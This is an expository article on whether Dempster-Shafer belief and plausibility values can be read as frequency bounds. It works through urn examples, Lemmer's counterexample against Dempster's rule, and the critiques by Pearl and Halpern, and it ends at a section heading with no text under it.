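# Whether Dempster-Shafer belief functions can be read as frequencies

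## Belief functions, frequency ratios and the urn

Dempster-Shafer theory is a mathematical framework for reasoning from imprecise or incomplete evidence. It gives a proposition two numbers, where ordinary probability theory gives one. The belief measures how far the evidence supports the proposition, and the plausibility (or upper probability) measures how far the evidence leaves it open. The theory uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from several sources. *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) lists robotic perception, medicine, target tracking, auditing and finance among its applications.

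Suppose a diagnostic program outputs belief 0.2 and plausibility 0.5 for the proposition that a patient has hepatitis. Many readers will take this to mean that at least 20% and at most 50% of patients like this one have hepatitis. Is there any population in which these two numbers are proportions?

In *Identification and Interpretation of Belief Structure in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2017), Kłopotek called the relation between frequencies and the theory one of the theory's most important open questions. If there is no such relation, nobody can build a Dempster-Shafer model from data or run an experiment that compares one with real data. John Lemmer, an engineer at RCA, had made the same point at a 1985 workshop. In *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013), the version now in circulation, Lemmer argued that ranges of confidence are useless if they have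 no testable meaning.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a question with exactly one correct answer. The frame of discernment, or frame, is the list of possible answers. The list must be complete, and no two answers can both be correct. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a 1984 introduction for builders of medical software, Gordon and Shortliffe use the example of a patient with jaundice and simplify the possible causes to four: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Each subset of the frame stands for a proposition. For example, {hepatitis, cirrhosis} stands for the proposition that the cause is one of those two.

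A mass function m distributes a total of 1 over the subsets of the frame, with nothing on the empty set. Any subset with positive mass is a focal set. The mass m(A) is the support that the evidence gives to A as a whole, without dividing it among A's members. In one of Gordon and Shortliffe's examples, a finding supports hepatitis or cirrhosis with strength 0.6 but doesn't distinguish between them, so m({hepatitis, cirrhosis}) = 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 goes to the whole frame. A probability distribution would have to put that 0.4 on the other two diseases in the frame, gallstones and pancreatic cancer, although the finding supports neither.

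Belief and plausibility are sums of masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

The numbers in the opening question come from putting mass 0.2 on {hepatitis}, 0.3 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.5 on {gallstones, pancreatic cancer}. Only the first of these sets lies inside {hepatitis}, so the belief in hepatitis is 0.2. The second set also contains hepatitis, so its mass counts towards the plausibility, which is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Plausibility is also 1 minus the total mass on sets that exclude hepatitis, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since any one of m, Bel and Pl determines the other two, writers often use "belief function" for all three together.

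A mass function can also express complete ignorance. The vacuous belief function puts mass 1 on the whole frame, which gives each individual diagnosis belief 0 and plausibility 1. Gordon and Shortliffe contrast this with the usual probabilistic way of representing ignorance, which assigns 0.25 to each of the four diseases and so implies that they are equally likely. If every focal set has just one member, belief and plausibility are equal and the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution, which *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) calls a "Bayesian" belief function.

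### Dempster's rule

Suppose two sources supply mass functions m₁ and m₂ on the same frame. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs of sets may have nothing in common. The total product mass on such pairs is the conflict, κ:

κ = the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

The rule drops this mass and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1 again. For every non-empty A,

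(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − κ)

If κ equals 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result.

Gordon and Shortliffe combine the finding above with another that counts against hepatitis with strength 0.7. Evidence against hepatitis is evidence for the other three diseases, so its mass function puts 0.7 on {cirrhosis, gallstones, pancreatic cancer} and 0.3 on the whole frame. The products are:

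| | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}: 0.7 | whole frame: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.6** | {cirrhosis}: 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.18 |
| **whole frame: 0.4** | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}: 0.28 | whole frame: 0.12 |

Every pair of sets overlaps, so the conflict is 0 and no rescaling is needed. Cirrhosis now has belief 0.42, although neither finding alone supported it specifically.

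If a further test supports hepatitis with strength 0.8 and leaves 0.2 on the whole frame, the 0.8 conflicts with the mass on {cirrhosis} and {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}, since neither set contains hepatitis. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.56, so the rule discards more than half of the product mass. Hepatitis has a mass of 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.24, and dividing this by 0.44 gives a belief of about 0.55. Its plausibility is about 0.68.

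Sources can be combined in any order without changing the result. Rescaling is more contentious, and Dempster's rule can give counterintuitive results when the sources conflict strongly. Engineers still use the rule to fuse evidence, and *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) is one of many attempts to fix this problem. The multiplication also assumes that the sources are independent, which is hard to define precisely when two sensors examine the same object.

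### From Fisher's problem to expert systems

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in the 1960s while trying to extend R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument. Fisher meant the argument to yield probabilities for an unknown quantity from data, without the prior probabilities that Bayesian inference needs, but it failed for discrete data, such as yes-or-no answers. Dempster (2010) recalled in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* that when he adapted the argument to such data, he got upper and lower probabilities.

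Dempster published the general construction in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). It starts with an ordinary probability distribution on one space and a mapping from each point of that space to a set of points in another. Each point's probability is assigned to the whole set, as in a mass function. The paper also contains the rule for combining sources. A year later, in *A Generalization of Bayesian Inference*, Dempster treated Bayesian analysis as a special case of the scheme.

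Glenn Shafer attended Dempster's course on statistical inference in 1971. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), he reinterpreted Dempster's lower probabilities as degrees of belief and dropped the idea that they are lower bounds over a class of probability distributions. Smets, another leading developer of the theory, also distinguished Dempster's work, which did not aim to model anyone's beliefs, from Shafer's use of it.

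Few people besides Dempster and Shafer worked on belief functions in the 1970s. According to Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), that changed in August 1981, when three papers at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver proposed using the theory to reason under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett, who wrote one of them, gave the theory its present name. Another, *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources* (1981) by Thomas Garvey, John Lowrance and Martin Fischler, represented the likelihood of each proposition as an interval from its support to its plausibility and combined evidence from multiple sensors.

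The timing helped because expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case, were attracting money and attention, and their builders needed a way to handle uncertain rules. MYCIN, a program that identified the organism behind an infection, used "certainty factors", which Gordon and Shortliffe considered ad hoc. They wanted a method that could follow a doctor's reasoning as evidence narrows the possibilities. For instance, a laboratory smear may show that an organism is gram-negative, which rules out many species without ranking the rest. A mass on the set of gram-negative organisms represents this directly.

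Gordon and Shortliffe also preferred the way Dempster's rule treats disagreement. If one rule supports a hypothesis with strength 0.5 and another opposes it with strength 0.5, MYCIN's certainty factors cancel to 0, the same value as for no evidence. Dempster's rule leaves one third of the mass on the hypothesis, one third on its negation and one third uncommitted. They based their case on how well the theory matched expert reasoning, and had not yet implemented it in MYCIN when they wrote.

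In the foreword to a later collection, Shafer credited artificial intelligence with freeing belief functions from a statistical mindset in which degrees of belief had to be "either frequencies or betting rates". Yet many of the new applications used sensors and other statistical evidence, and Lemmer suspected that their designers were relying on statistical intuition to interpret the output. If so, that intuition needed to be checked against a case where the frequencies can be counted.

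### The urn

The standard case for counting is an urn of labelled balls. The urn in the following sections holds 100 balls, each with exactly one true label: 30 are a, 30 are b and 40 are c. The a balls are light and the others are heavy. The a and b balls are red and the c balls are blue. The weights and colours come from Lemmer, who did not specify the number of balls of each kind.

In ordinary probability theory, an experiment consists of drawing one ball and looking at it. If every ball has the same chance of being drawn, the probability of drawing an a is the share of a balls in the urn, 0.3. Shares of separate groups add up, so the probability of drawing a red ball is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the urn is too big to count, one can estimate the share by repeatedly drawing a ball, noting its label and putting it back. After 100 draws, the estimated share of a has a standard deviation of about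 0.046 around the true 0.3, and after 10,000 draws about 0.0046.

A conditional probability is also a share, but of only part of the urn. Suppose someone draws a ball, sees that it is red and wants the probability that it is an a. The 40 blue balls are ruled out, and 30 of the 60 red balls are a, so the probability is 0.5. The usual formula divides the share of balls that are both red and a by the share that are red, which gives the same answer, 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

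Lemmer extends the counting to uncertain observations. In bad light, an observer might be only 80% sure that the ball is red. One can then make up a new collection, with 80% of its balls drawn at random from the red ones and 20% from the blue ones. The revised probability is the share of *a* balls in this collection, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4.

So each of these calculations models something one could do with the balls. Lemmer asked what operation on the balls Dempster's rule models.

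Posing that question requires another kind of label. In the Dempster-Shafer setting, the observer cannot see a ball's true label and must rely on sensors, each of which narrows the possibilities to some subset of the frame. The subset that an observation assigns to a ball is called a sensor label. In Lemmer's example, a photograph of a sailboat taken in mist shows only that the boat is a catamaran, so the boat's sensor label is the set of all catamaran types. A sensor is accurate if its label always contains the true label.

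For the 100 balls the frame is {a, b, c}. A scale can tell light from heavy, and a camera can tell red from blue:

| True label | Number of balls | Weight and colour | Label from the scale | Label from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | light, red | {a} | {a, b} |
| b | 30 | heavy, red | {b, c} | {a, b} |
| c | 40 | heavy, blue | {b, c} | {c} |

Both sensors are accurate, and no ball is both light and blue, so anyone who kept the two readings for each ball together could always name its true label. But Dempster's rule uses only the two mass functions, which don't record which readings occurred on the same ball.

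Reading belief functions as frequencies raises separate questions. The first is whether the belief and plausibility from a single sensor can serve as lower and upper limits on the true shares of a, b and c. If they can, the second is whether those limits still hold after Dempster's rule combines the scale with the camera. Lemmer showed that they can fail after this combination even when neither sensor ever makes a mistake.

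An observer who learns that a ball is red can count within the 60 red balls, as above. Dempster-Shafer theory instead conditions by applying Dempster's rule with a second mass function that puts mass 1 on {a, b}. The remaining question is whether the resulting belief and plausibility bound the shares among the red balls.

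## A single belief function as bounds on frequencies

The frequency interpretation works for a single accurate sensor, and counting is enough to prove it. Suppose the scale jams on some of the 100 balls. It gives 20 balls the label {a} and 50 the label {b, c}. The other 30 get no reading, so their label is the whole frame, {a, b, c}. Every label still contains the ball's true label, so the scale is accurate. Of the 30 balls without a reading, 10 are a and 20 are b or c, but we can't tell this from the labels.

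Lemmer turns such a sensor into a mass function by letting m(T) be the share of balls with the label T. Here m({a}) = 0.2, m({b, c}) = 0.5 and m({a, b, c}) = 0.3. Adding up masses gives the belief and plausibility of each set:

| Set A | Bel(A) | True share | Pl(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| {a, b} | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
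| {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Every true share lies between the belief and the plausibility. The masses come from a count of all 100 balls; estimating them from a sample would add sampling error.

### Why the limits hold

Take any set of answers A and sort the balls by how their labels relate to it.

- If a ball's label lies inside A, its true label is in A, because an accurate label contains the true one. These balls make up a share Bel(A) of the urn.
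- If the label has nothing in common with A, the true label is not in A. These balls make up a share 1 − Pl(A).
- If the label overlaps A but also extends beyond it, the true label may or may not be in A. These undecided balls make up the remaining share, Pl(A) − Bel(A).

The true share of A is therefore Bel(A) plus the share of balls that are undecided and have a true label in A. That extra share is between 0 and Pl(A) − Bel(A), so the true share is between Bel(A) and Pl(A). For {a}, the true share is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

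No tighter limits are possible. Each undecided ball's label contains at least one answer inside A and at least one outside it. The share of A is exactly Bel(A) if the true answer is outside A for every undecided ball, and Pl(A) if it is inside A for every one. Both cases fit the same label counts and an accurate sensor, so someone who sees only the labels can't rule out either. In the example, the 30 balls without a reading might all be b or c, so that a makes up 20% of the urn, or they might all be a, which brings its share to 50%.

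Narrowing the limits requires a further assumption. If the scale jammed at random, regardless of weight, the 70 balls with a reading would be a fair sample, and 20/70, or about 0.29, would be a reasonable estimate of the share of a. The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 hold without that assumption, even if the scale jammed only on light balls.

These bounds apply to each set separately, however. The share of b can be 0 only if all 50 balls labelled {b, c} are c, and then the share of c is at least 0.5, far above its minimum of 0. The minimum shares of a, b and c add up to 0.2, while the actual shares in any urn add up to 1, so no urn has all three at their minimum. Lemmer makes the same point about the ranges a belief function gives. The three beliefs therefore cannot be used together as shares in one calculation.

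The proof depends on the labels being accurate. If they can be false, the same label counts could come from an urn of 100 b balls, with 20 false {a} labels, or from an urn of 100 a balls, with 50 false {b, c} labels. Lemmer concludes that labels that can be false give no information about the possible range. A limit on the number of errors would restore part of the guarantee. If at most 5 of the 100 labels are false, then at least 15 of the balls labeled {a} are a, and at most 5 of the balls labeled {b, c} are a. The share of a must then lie between 0.15 and 0.55. But the label counts don't show how many labels are false, so somebody has to check the labels on a number of balls against what the balls really are.

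### A floor under the truth and an exact count of labels

The belief of 0.2 in {a} means that exactly 20% of the balls have a label that implies a, and that at least 20% of the balls are a. In general, Bel(A) is the frequency with which the label implies A, and Pl(A) is the frequency with which the label leaves A possible.

Checking the exact frequency requires only a log of the scale's readings. The frequency is correct even if some labels are false, because it describes the labels, not the balls. Checking the bound requires the true labels, and a true share of 0.15 would prove that the scale had made mistakes. If every label that implies A is correct, A is true at least as often as a label implies it, so the exact frequency is also a lower bound.

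The number someone needs depends on the task. A buyer who pays for each of the a balls in the urn needs their true share, 0.3, and the belief of 0.2 is only a lower bound on it. A factory that uses the scale to fill a bin with nothing but a balls needs the share of balls it can identify as a with certainty, which is exactly 0.2. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, calls this share a probability of provability.

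### Dempster's multivalued mapping

Both numbers come from the general construction in Dempster's 1967 paper, reprinted in Liu and Yager's collection of classic works on belief functions. The construction starts with a space X that has a known probability measure μ, and assigns a set Γx to each point x in X. The lower probability of a set A is the probability that Γx lies inside A, and the upper probability is the probability that Γx overlaps A. In the urn example, X is the set of 100 balls, μ gives each ball probability 1/100, and Γx is the label on ball x.

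Dempster also allowed Γx to be empty. He removed such points and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, so the resulting bounds describe only the remaining points. A single accurate sensor never produces an empty label, so it gives no reason to remove any balls.

Points of X don't have to be individual balls. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, derives the lower probability from the usual formula for total probability,

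P(A) = the sum over x of P(A | x) · P(x)

where P(x) is known and P(A | x) is not. If Γx lies inside A, P(A | x) has to be 1. Otherwise, the lowest value it could have is 0. Setting it to 0 wherever possible leaves the total probability of the points whose sets lie inside A, which is Bel(A). For the urn, let the three points be the three possible labels. The share of a is 1 among balls with the label {a}, 0 among those with {b, c} and 1/3 among those with no reading, so the total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.3. The observer knows every number in this sum except the 1/3.

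In another example from Smets, an officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard a camp with three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. The belief that the guard is at post 1 is 1/3, the chance that the officer picks the third soldier. If the officer makes a new draw every night, the guard will be at post 1 on at least a third of nights in the long run, and perhaps on all of them, depending on where the other two soldiers go.

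In each of these examples, the limits enclose a true frequency. Smets stresses that Dempster's inequality Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A) is meaningful only because P(A) exists, even though nobody knows its value. The urn meets that condition because every ball has a true label. Smets's own theory of belief does not require P(A) to exist.

### Inner measures

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, computer scientists then at IBM, connected belief functions to an older idea in probability theory, that a probability measure doesn't have to assign a number to every event. Lecture slides from Northern Kentucky University give the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 70 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.3 and the probability of drawing a blue or yellow one is 0.7, but "red or yellow" has no assigned probability.

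The inner measure of an event is the largest probability assigned to any event inside it. For "red or yellow" it is 0.3, because red is the only event inside "red or yellow" that is assigned a positive probability. The outer measure of an event is the smallest probability assigned to any event that contains it, which is 1 for "red or yellow". The urn could hold anything from 0 to 70 yellow balls, and the smallest share of "red or yellow" across these 71 possibilities is also 0.3. The inner measure is always the best lower bound for an event that has no assigned probability.

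*A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern 2013, dating from 1990) describes a general version of this situation. Someone divides a set into blocks that don't overlap, picks a block with known probabilities, and then picks a member of that block with unknown probabilities. The lowest possible probabilities of the events form a belief function, with each block's probability as its mass. For the urn with yellow balls, m({red}) = 0.3 and m({blue, yellow}) = 0.7.

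On a fixed frame, only some belief functions are inner measures. Voorbraak (1992) showed this in *Belief functions and inner measures*, qualifying Halpern and Fagin's earlier claim that the two are essentially the same class of functions. For example, the jammed scale's belief function is not an inner measure on {a, b, c}. An inner measure on that frame puts its mass on blocks that don't overlap, but the scale's focal set {a, b, c} overlaps its other focal sets, {a} and {b, c}.

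Voorbraak also showed that every belief function is an inner measure on some refinement of the frame, which splits the original answers into finer ones. For the scale, recording the reading together with the true label is enough. The six possible cases are then "a, light", "b, heavy", "c, heavy" and each of the three labels with no reading. The readings divide these cases into three blocks with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The event "the ball is an a" consists of "a, light" and "a, no reading". The only block inside it is "light", so its inner measure is 0.2, which equals its belief. Halpern and Fagin's claim is exact for formulas, such as "the ball is an a", because one formula can be true in several of the finer cases. According to Voorbraak, their way of assigning probabilities to formulas hides the need for a refinement.

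In frequency terms, the masses are ordinary probabilities of the readings. The uncertainty comes from asking about events that the readings don't determine.

### The distributions compatible with a belief function

A probability distribution P on the frame is compatible with Bel if P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every set A. It follows that P(A) ≤ Pl(A), because P(A) = 1 − P(not A) ≤ 1 − Bel(not A) = Pl(A). Fagin and Halpern state the theorem that, for every set A, Bel(A) is the smallest value of P(A) among the compatible distributions and Pl(A) is the largest. Bel is therefore the lower envelope of these distributions. Machine-learning researchers also use the set of compatible distributions, which *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) calls a credal set, to describe uncertainty about the distribution behind a training sample.

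For the jammed scale, the compatible distributions are those that give a between 0.2 and 0.5 and divide the rest between b and c in any way. It is easy to find urns with an accurate scale and the same label counts that match some of these distributions. The proof about limits shows that any such urn has a compatible distribution. It is harder to prove the converse, that every compatible distribution has such an urn, because a distribution might satisfy every inequality and still be impossible to produce by choosing one answer from each label.

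Dempster proved that this never happens. Attach a payoff to each answer, for example 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for c. The mean payoff in an urn is then

1 + the share of {b, c} + the share of {c}

The mean is lowest, at 1.5, when every ball has the lowest-value answer in its label. The 20 balls with the label {a} and the 30 with no reading become a, and the other 50 become b. The shares of {b, c} and {c} are then 0.5 and 0, which equal the beliefs in those sets, and no compatible distribution can give them smaller shares. Both minimums can occur together because {c} lies inside {b, c}. Giving each ball its highest-value answer produces the largest possible mean, 2.6, and the true mean is 2.1.

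The same argument works for any payoffs, so the compatible distributions and the distributions that come from choosing answers have the same lowest and highest mean for every payoff. Both sets are closed and convex, meaning they include their own boundary and any mixture of their members. Two such sets must be identical if these means always agree.

Course slides from NC State University (2022) state the result in terms of allocations, where an allocation divides each mass among the members of its set. One allocation splits every mass equally. For the scale, it gives a, b and c shares of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, while the true shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The label counts give no reason to prefer this allocation to any other. A version of the theorem also holds on infinite sets, a result that *Statistical inference with belief functions* attributes to the statistician Larry Wasserman.

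Any belief function on a finite frame can describe an accurate sensor if its masses are rational numbers. We can construct an example by giving enough balls sensor labels in proportion to the masses, then choosing each ball's true label from the set in its sensor label. Such a belief function therefore always has a possible frequency reading, but whether that reading is correct for a particular population depends on whether the masses came from accurate labels.

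### Frequency knowledge that no belief function expresses

The converse of the theorem is false. A set of distributions always has a lower envelope, but that envelope may not be a belief function. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example, restated here with urns. Suppose an urn holds either 25 balls each of a, b, c and d, or 50 a and 50 c. In both cases {a, b} has a share of 0.5, and so does {b, c}. The lowest possible share is 0 for b and 0.75 for {a, b, c}.

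If these minimum shares were beliefs, the masses inside {a, b} would add up to 0.5, and so would the masses inside {b, c}. The two sums would have no mass in common, because the belief in b is 0. The belief in {a, b, c} would therefore have to be 1, but its minimum share is only 0.75.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives simpler cases. In one, exactly one of three events occurs, and each is known only to have probability at most 1/2. The belief in each event would have to be 0, and the belief in each pair would have to be 1/2, because the third event has plausibility 1/2. Each pair would therefore need a mass of 1/2, and the three masses would add up to 1.5. Dempster had already described this case in 1967 and calculated that the whole frame would need a mass of −1/2 to bring the total back to 1.

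A belief function can represent two caps of this kind. Halpern considers a bag of 100 marbles with at most 50 yellow and at most 50 blue, where the rest are red. A mass of 0.5 on {red, blue} and 0.5 on {red, yellow} gives the right limits for every set. If we add a third cap, that at most 50 marbles are red, no belief function gives the right limits for every set.

Even when the limits do form a belief function, they can lose information. Halpern compares the bag with two caps to one known to contain equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles. Every set of colours has the same lowest and highest shares in both bags, so the bags have the same belief function, although the numbers of blue and yellow marbles are known to be equal in only one of them.

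Pearl concedes that people rarely know precise limits like "at most 1/2". He thinks it is more common to know that two events each have probability 1/2 but not how often they occur together. Suppose one person counts 50 red balls among 100 and another counts 50 light ones, but nobody records which balls are both. Each of the four combinations of colour and weight could include anywhere from 0 to 50 balls, so each must have belief 0. Red, blue, light and heavy each cover two combinations and have a known share of 0.5, so each of these four pairs would need a mass of 0.5. The masses would then total 2, but they must total 1, so no belief function gives these bounds.

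Conditional frequencies lead to the same problem. Suppose that 60% of the red balls and 90% of the blue balls are light, the rest are heavy, and the share of red balls is unknown. Any of the four combinations of color and weight could have a share of 0, so each has a mass of 0. The minimum share is 0.6 for light balls, 0.1 for heavy balls, 0.1 for "red and light, or blue and heavy", and 0.4 for "red and heavy, or blue and light". Each of these four pairs of combinations therefore needs a mass equal to its minimum share, but the total is 1.2, and masses must sum to 1. Pearl considers cases like this, where the conditional probabilities are known and the prior probabilities are not, very common.

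A belief function also cannot always express the knowledge that two properties are independent. Suppose that half of the balls are red and that colour is independent of weight, but the share of light balls is unknown. Then the share of balls that are either red and light or blue and heavy is exactly 0.5, whatever the share of light balls is. A belief function that gives exactly 0.5 both to this event and to red must put all its mass on single combinations of colour and weight. It then also gives an exact share of light balls, even though that share is unknown.

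Pearl concluded that the states of knowledge belief functions can represent are "rather rare". Liu and Yager left Pearl's criticism out of their collection because they thought it misunderstood basic concepts. They held that a belief function is meant to represent knowledge based on evidence and was never meant to stand for an imprecise probability. Dempster knew about the restriction from the start and accepted it because deriving all the bounds from one measure μ made his rules for conditioning and combination possible.

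In their reply, Liu and Yager may defend the theory as an account of evidence, but they concede Pearl's point for anyone who wants to read the numbers as frequencies. Smets, who rejects that reading, asks its supporters why the lower limits should form a belief function. Data from an accurate sensor give a reason, because the sensor's label counts are the masses. Frequency data in other forms, such as caps, conditional shares or separate counts of two properties, often give no such reason.

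Two sensors produce such separate counts when nobody has matched their readings ball by ball. In Pearl's example with 50 red and 50 light balls, Dempster's rule would still return a belief function that gives each combination of colour and weight a share of exactly 0.25, although the true share could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

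## Lemmer's proof that combined beliefs miss the true frequencies

In Pearl's example nobody knew how many balls were both light and red, so the rule's figure of 0.25 might have been right. Lemmer's example uses the scale and the camera from the 100-ball urn, both working correctly. Here the true shares of a, b and c are known, and the rule's output is wrong for all three.

### What Lemmer assumes

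Lemmer assumes that each ball has exactly one true label before anyone looks at it, and that a sensor's reading doesn't change that label. Lemmer also assumes that both sensors are accurate and that each mass is a share of the balls. For a single sensor, belief and plausibility are then valid lower and upper limits on the true shares.

Lemmer then adds a test. The mass function produced by combining two such functions is empirically meaningful only if its belief and plausibility are still correct limits on the shares in the urn. Defenders of the theory are most likely to object here. Smets, for example, doesn't think a degree of belief has to bound anything. But the test is hard to reject if you already read each sensor's numbers as limits on frequencies, because the balls and the frame are the same before and after the combination. Lemmer presents this reading of the numbers as reasonable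 and concedes that others are possible.

Users of Dempster's rule usually require that the two sources be independent. Lemmer considers the scale and the camera independent "in every practical sense". They are separate instruments, and among balls with the same true label, one instrument's reading does not help predict the other's.

### The counterexample

Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the true shares of the three kinds of ball. The labels from the scale and the camera then give the masses

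m₁({a}) = p(a), m₁({b, c}) = p(b) + p(c)

m₂({a, b}) = p(a) + p(b), m₂({c}) = p(c)

When Dempster's rule combines them, the only pair of labels with nothing in common is {a} and {c}, so the conflict is p(a)p(c). The only pair whose intersection is {a} is {a} and {a, b}, and since p(a) + p(b) = 1 − p(c), the combined belief in a is

Bel({a}) = p(a)(1 − p(c)) / (1 − p(a)p(c))

The other two intersections are {b} and {c}. Every focal set of the combined function has a single member, so belief equals plausibility and the interval for each label is a single point. That point must equal the label's true frequency to pass Lemmer's test.

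Lemmer checks whether it is at least high enough to serve as an upper limit on p(a). If it were, dividing both sides by p(a) would give

1 ≤ (1 − p(c)) / (1 − p(a)p(c))

This requires p(c) to be no larger than p(a)p(c). If the urn contains any c balls, p(a) is less than 1, so p(a)p(c) is smaller than p(c) and the inequality fails. The combined plausibility of a is therefore below the true share of a in every urn of this kind that contains both a and c balls.

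For the urn with 30 a, 30 b and 40 c balls, the numbers are:

| Scale and camera readings | True label | True share | Product of masses | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light, red | a | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.205 |
| heavy, red | b | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.477 |
| heavy, blue | c | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.318 |
| light, blue | none | 0 | 0.12 | dropped |

The products are the shares the urn would have if weight and colour were independent across all the balls. In that case, 12 of the 100 balls would be both light and blue. The urn contains no such balls, so the rule discards their 0.12 share and divides the other products by 0.88.

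In this example, the two separate mass functions are enough to find the correct shares, without matching the readings ball by ball. The scale gives an exact share of 0.3 for a and the camera gives an exact share of 0.4 for c, which leaves 0.3 for b. Dempster's rule replaces the correct figures for a and c with wrong ones.

The size of the error depends on the conflict, κ = p(a)p(c):

- The combined belief in a is too low by κ(1 − p(a)) / (1 − κ).
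- The combined belief in c is too low by κ(1 − p(c)) / (1 − κ).
- The combined belief in b is too high by κ(1 + p(b)) / (1 − κ).

All three errors disappear if the urn has no a balls or no c balls. One of the sensors then gives every ball the same label, which rules out only the answer missing from the urn, so the conflict is 0. At the other extreme, an urn with 50 a balls and 50 c balls has a conflict of 0.25, and the rule assigns each of the three labels a belief of 1/3, even though the urn contains no b balls.

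### Wider intervals and imperfect sensors

Since these intervals have no width, one might blame the failure on sensors that are too precise. The jammed scale, which gives no reading for 30 of the balls, is a way to check this. Combining it with the camera produces a conflict of 0.08 and these limits:

| Label | Belief | True share | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.130 | 0.3 | 0.326 |
| b | 0.326 | 0.3 | 0.522 |
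| c | 0.348 | 0.4 | 0.348 |

The interval for b is almost 0.2 wide but still misses the true share because its lower limit is too high, while the interval for a now contains the true share. The figure for c is still a single wrong number, although the camera's figure was correct before the combination.

The combined belief also misses the true frequency when the instruments are imperfect. Suppose each instrument misreads 1% of the balls at random. The scale then reads 30.4% of the balls as light, the camera reads 40.2% as blue, and the combined belief in a is 0.207, still far from 0.3. About 0.7% of the balls would get contradictory readings, while the rule's calculation implies 12.2%. Lemmer argues that real sensors would have to be very bad to contradict each other as often as unconditional independence implies, and that engineers try to build better ones.

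### What the example proves

Lemmer's algebra refutes the general claim that if two belief functions each bound the true frequencies, their combination by Dempster's rule does too. One urn would have been enough to refute it, but the algebra covers every mixture of the three kinds of ball that includes some a and some c. The sensors are also ordinary, since many instruments sort objects into a few classes with few errors.

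This doesn't mean the rule fails for every pair of accurate sensors, although Lemmer comes close to saying so. He argues that accurate sensors are never unconditionally independent "except in trivial cases". The argument is sound when some label from one sensor contradicts some label from the other. If the sensors were independent, some balls would get both labels, and at least one would be false.

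But every label from one sensor can also overlap every label from the other. Suppose the frame lists all four combinations of weight and colour, and the urn holds 25 balls of each. A scale that reports only weight and a camera that reports only colour are then accurate, informative and unconditionally independent. Dempster's rule gives each combination 0.25, its true share. This case is not trivial, so Lemmer's conclusion that the theory is "not appropriate" for accurate sensors is too broad.

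Lemmer also conjectures, more broadly, that under very unrestrictive conditions no way of reading belief functions as statements about a sample space remains valid under Dempster's rule. He says plainly that he cannot prove this and that other readings may exist. In the abstract he is less careful, writing that beliefs and upper probabilities "cannot be interpreted as frequency ratios" when they come from reasonably accurate observation, though his example proves this only for some combinations. Kłopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, later offered a frequency reading that does remain valid under the rule, but it requires changing the labels in the population with each combination.

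### The paradox

Besides the counterexample, Lemmer constructs a case in which the rule's limits are correct, because the balls receive their true labels only after two independent sensors have labelled them at random. He calls the combined result a paradox, since Dempster's rule can't be used on accurate observations of a population, and anyone who uses it must form beliefs "without studying the population".

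Accurate observation undermines the rule, which treats the sensors' labels as unrelated. Two accurate sensors respond to the same ball, so their labels tend to agree, and the more accurate the sensors are, the less often the labels contradict each other. Lemmer also observes that estimating a sensor's mass function is the same kind of task as estimating a Bayesian prior, since both describe the whole population. In the counterexample, the rule multiplies two descriptions of one urn, which in effect counts the urn twice.

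Lemmer returned to the subject in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a collection by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues that discusses a survey by Alessandro Saffiotti. He applied the result to sensors such as radar and infrared, whose low error rates make their evidence mutually dependent even when they operate separately. He proposed that the rule is best understood as a way to construct a sample space rather than learn about one that already exists.

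The 25-ball example shows that the paradox isn't universal. Both sensors accurately observe an existing population, and the rule still works because weight and colour happen to be independent in that urn. Someone would have to check that independence, since it can't be seen from the two mass functions. In the urn with 30, 30 and 40 balls, by contrast, the conflict of 0.12 is a warning, because any positive conflict between sensors known to be accurate proves that they are not unconditionally independent.

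### Expected utility and the applications

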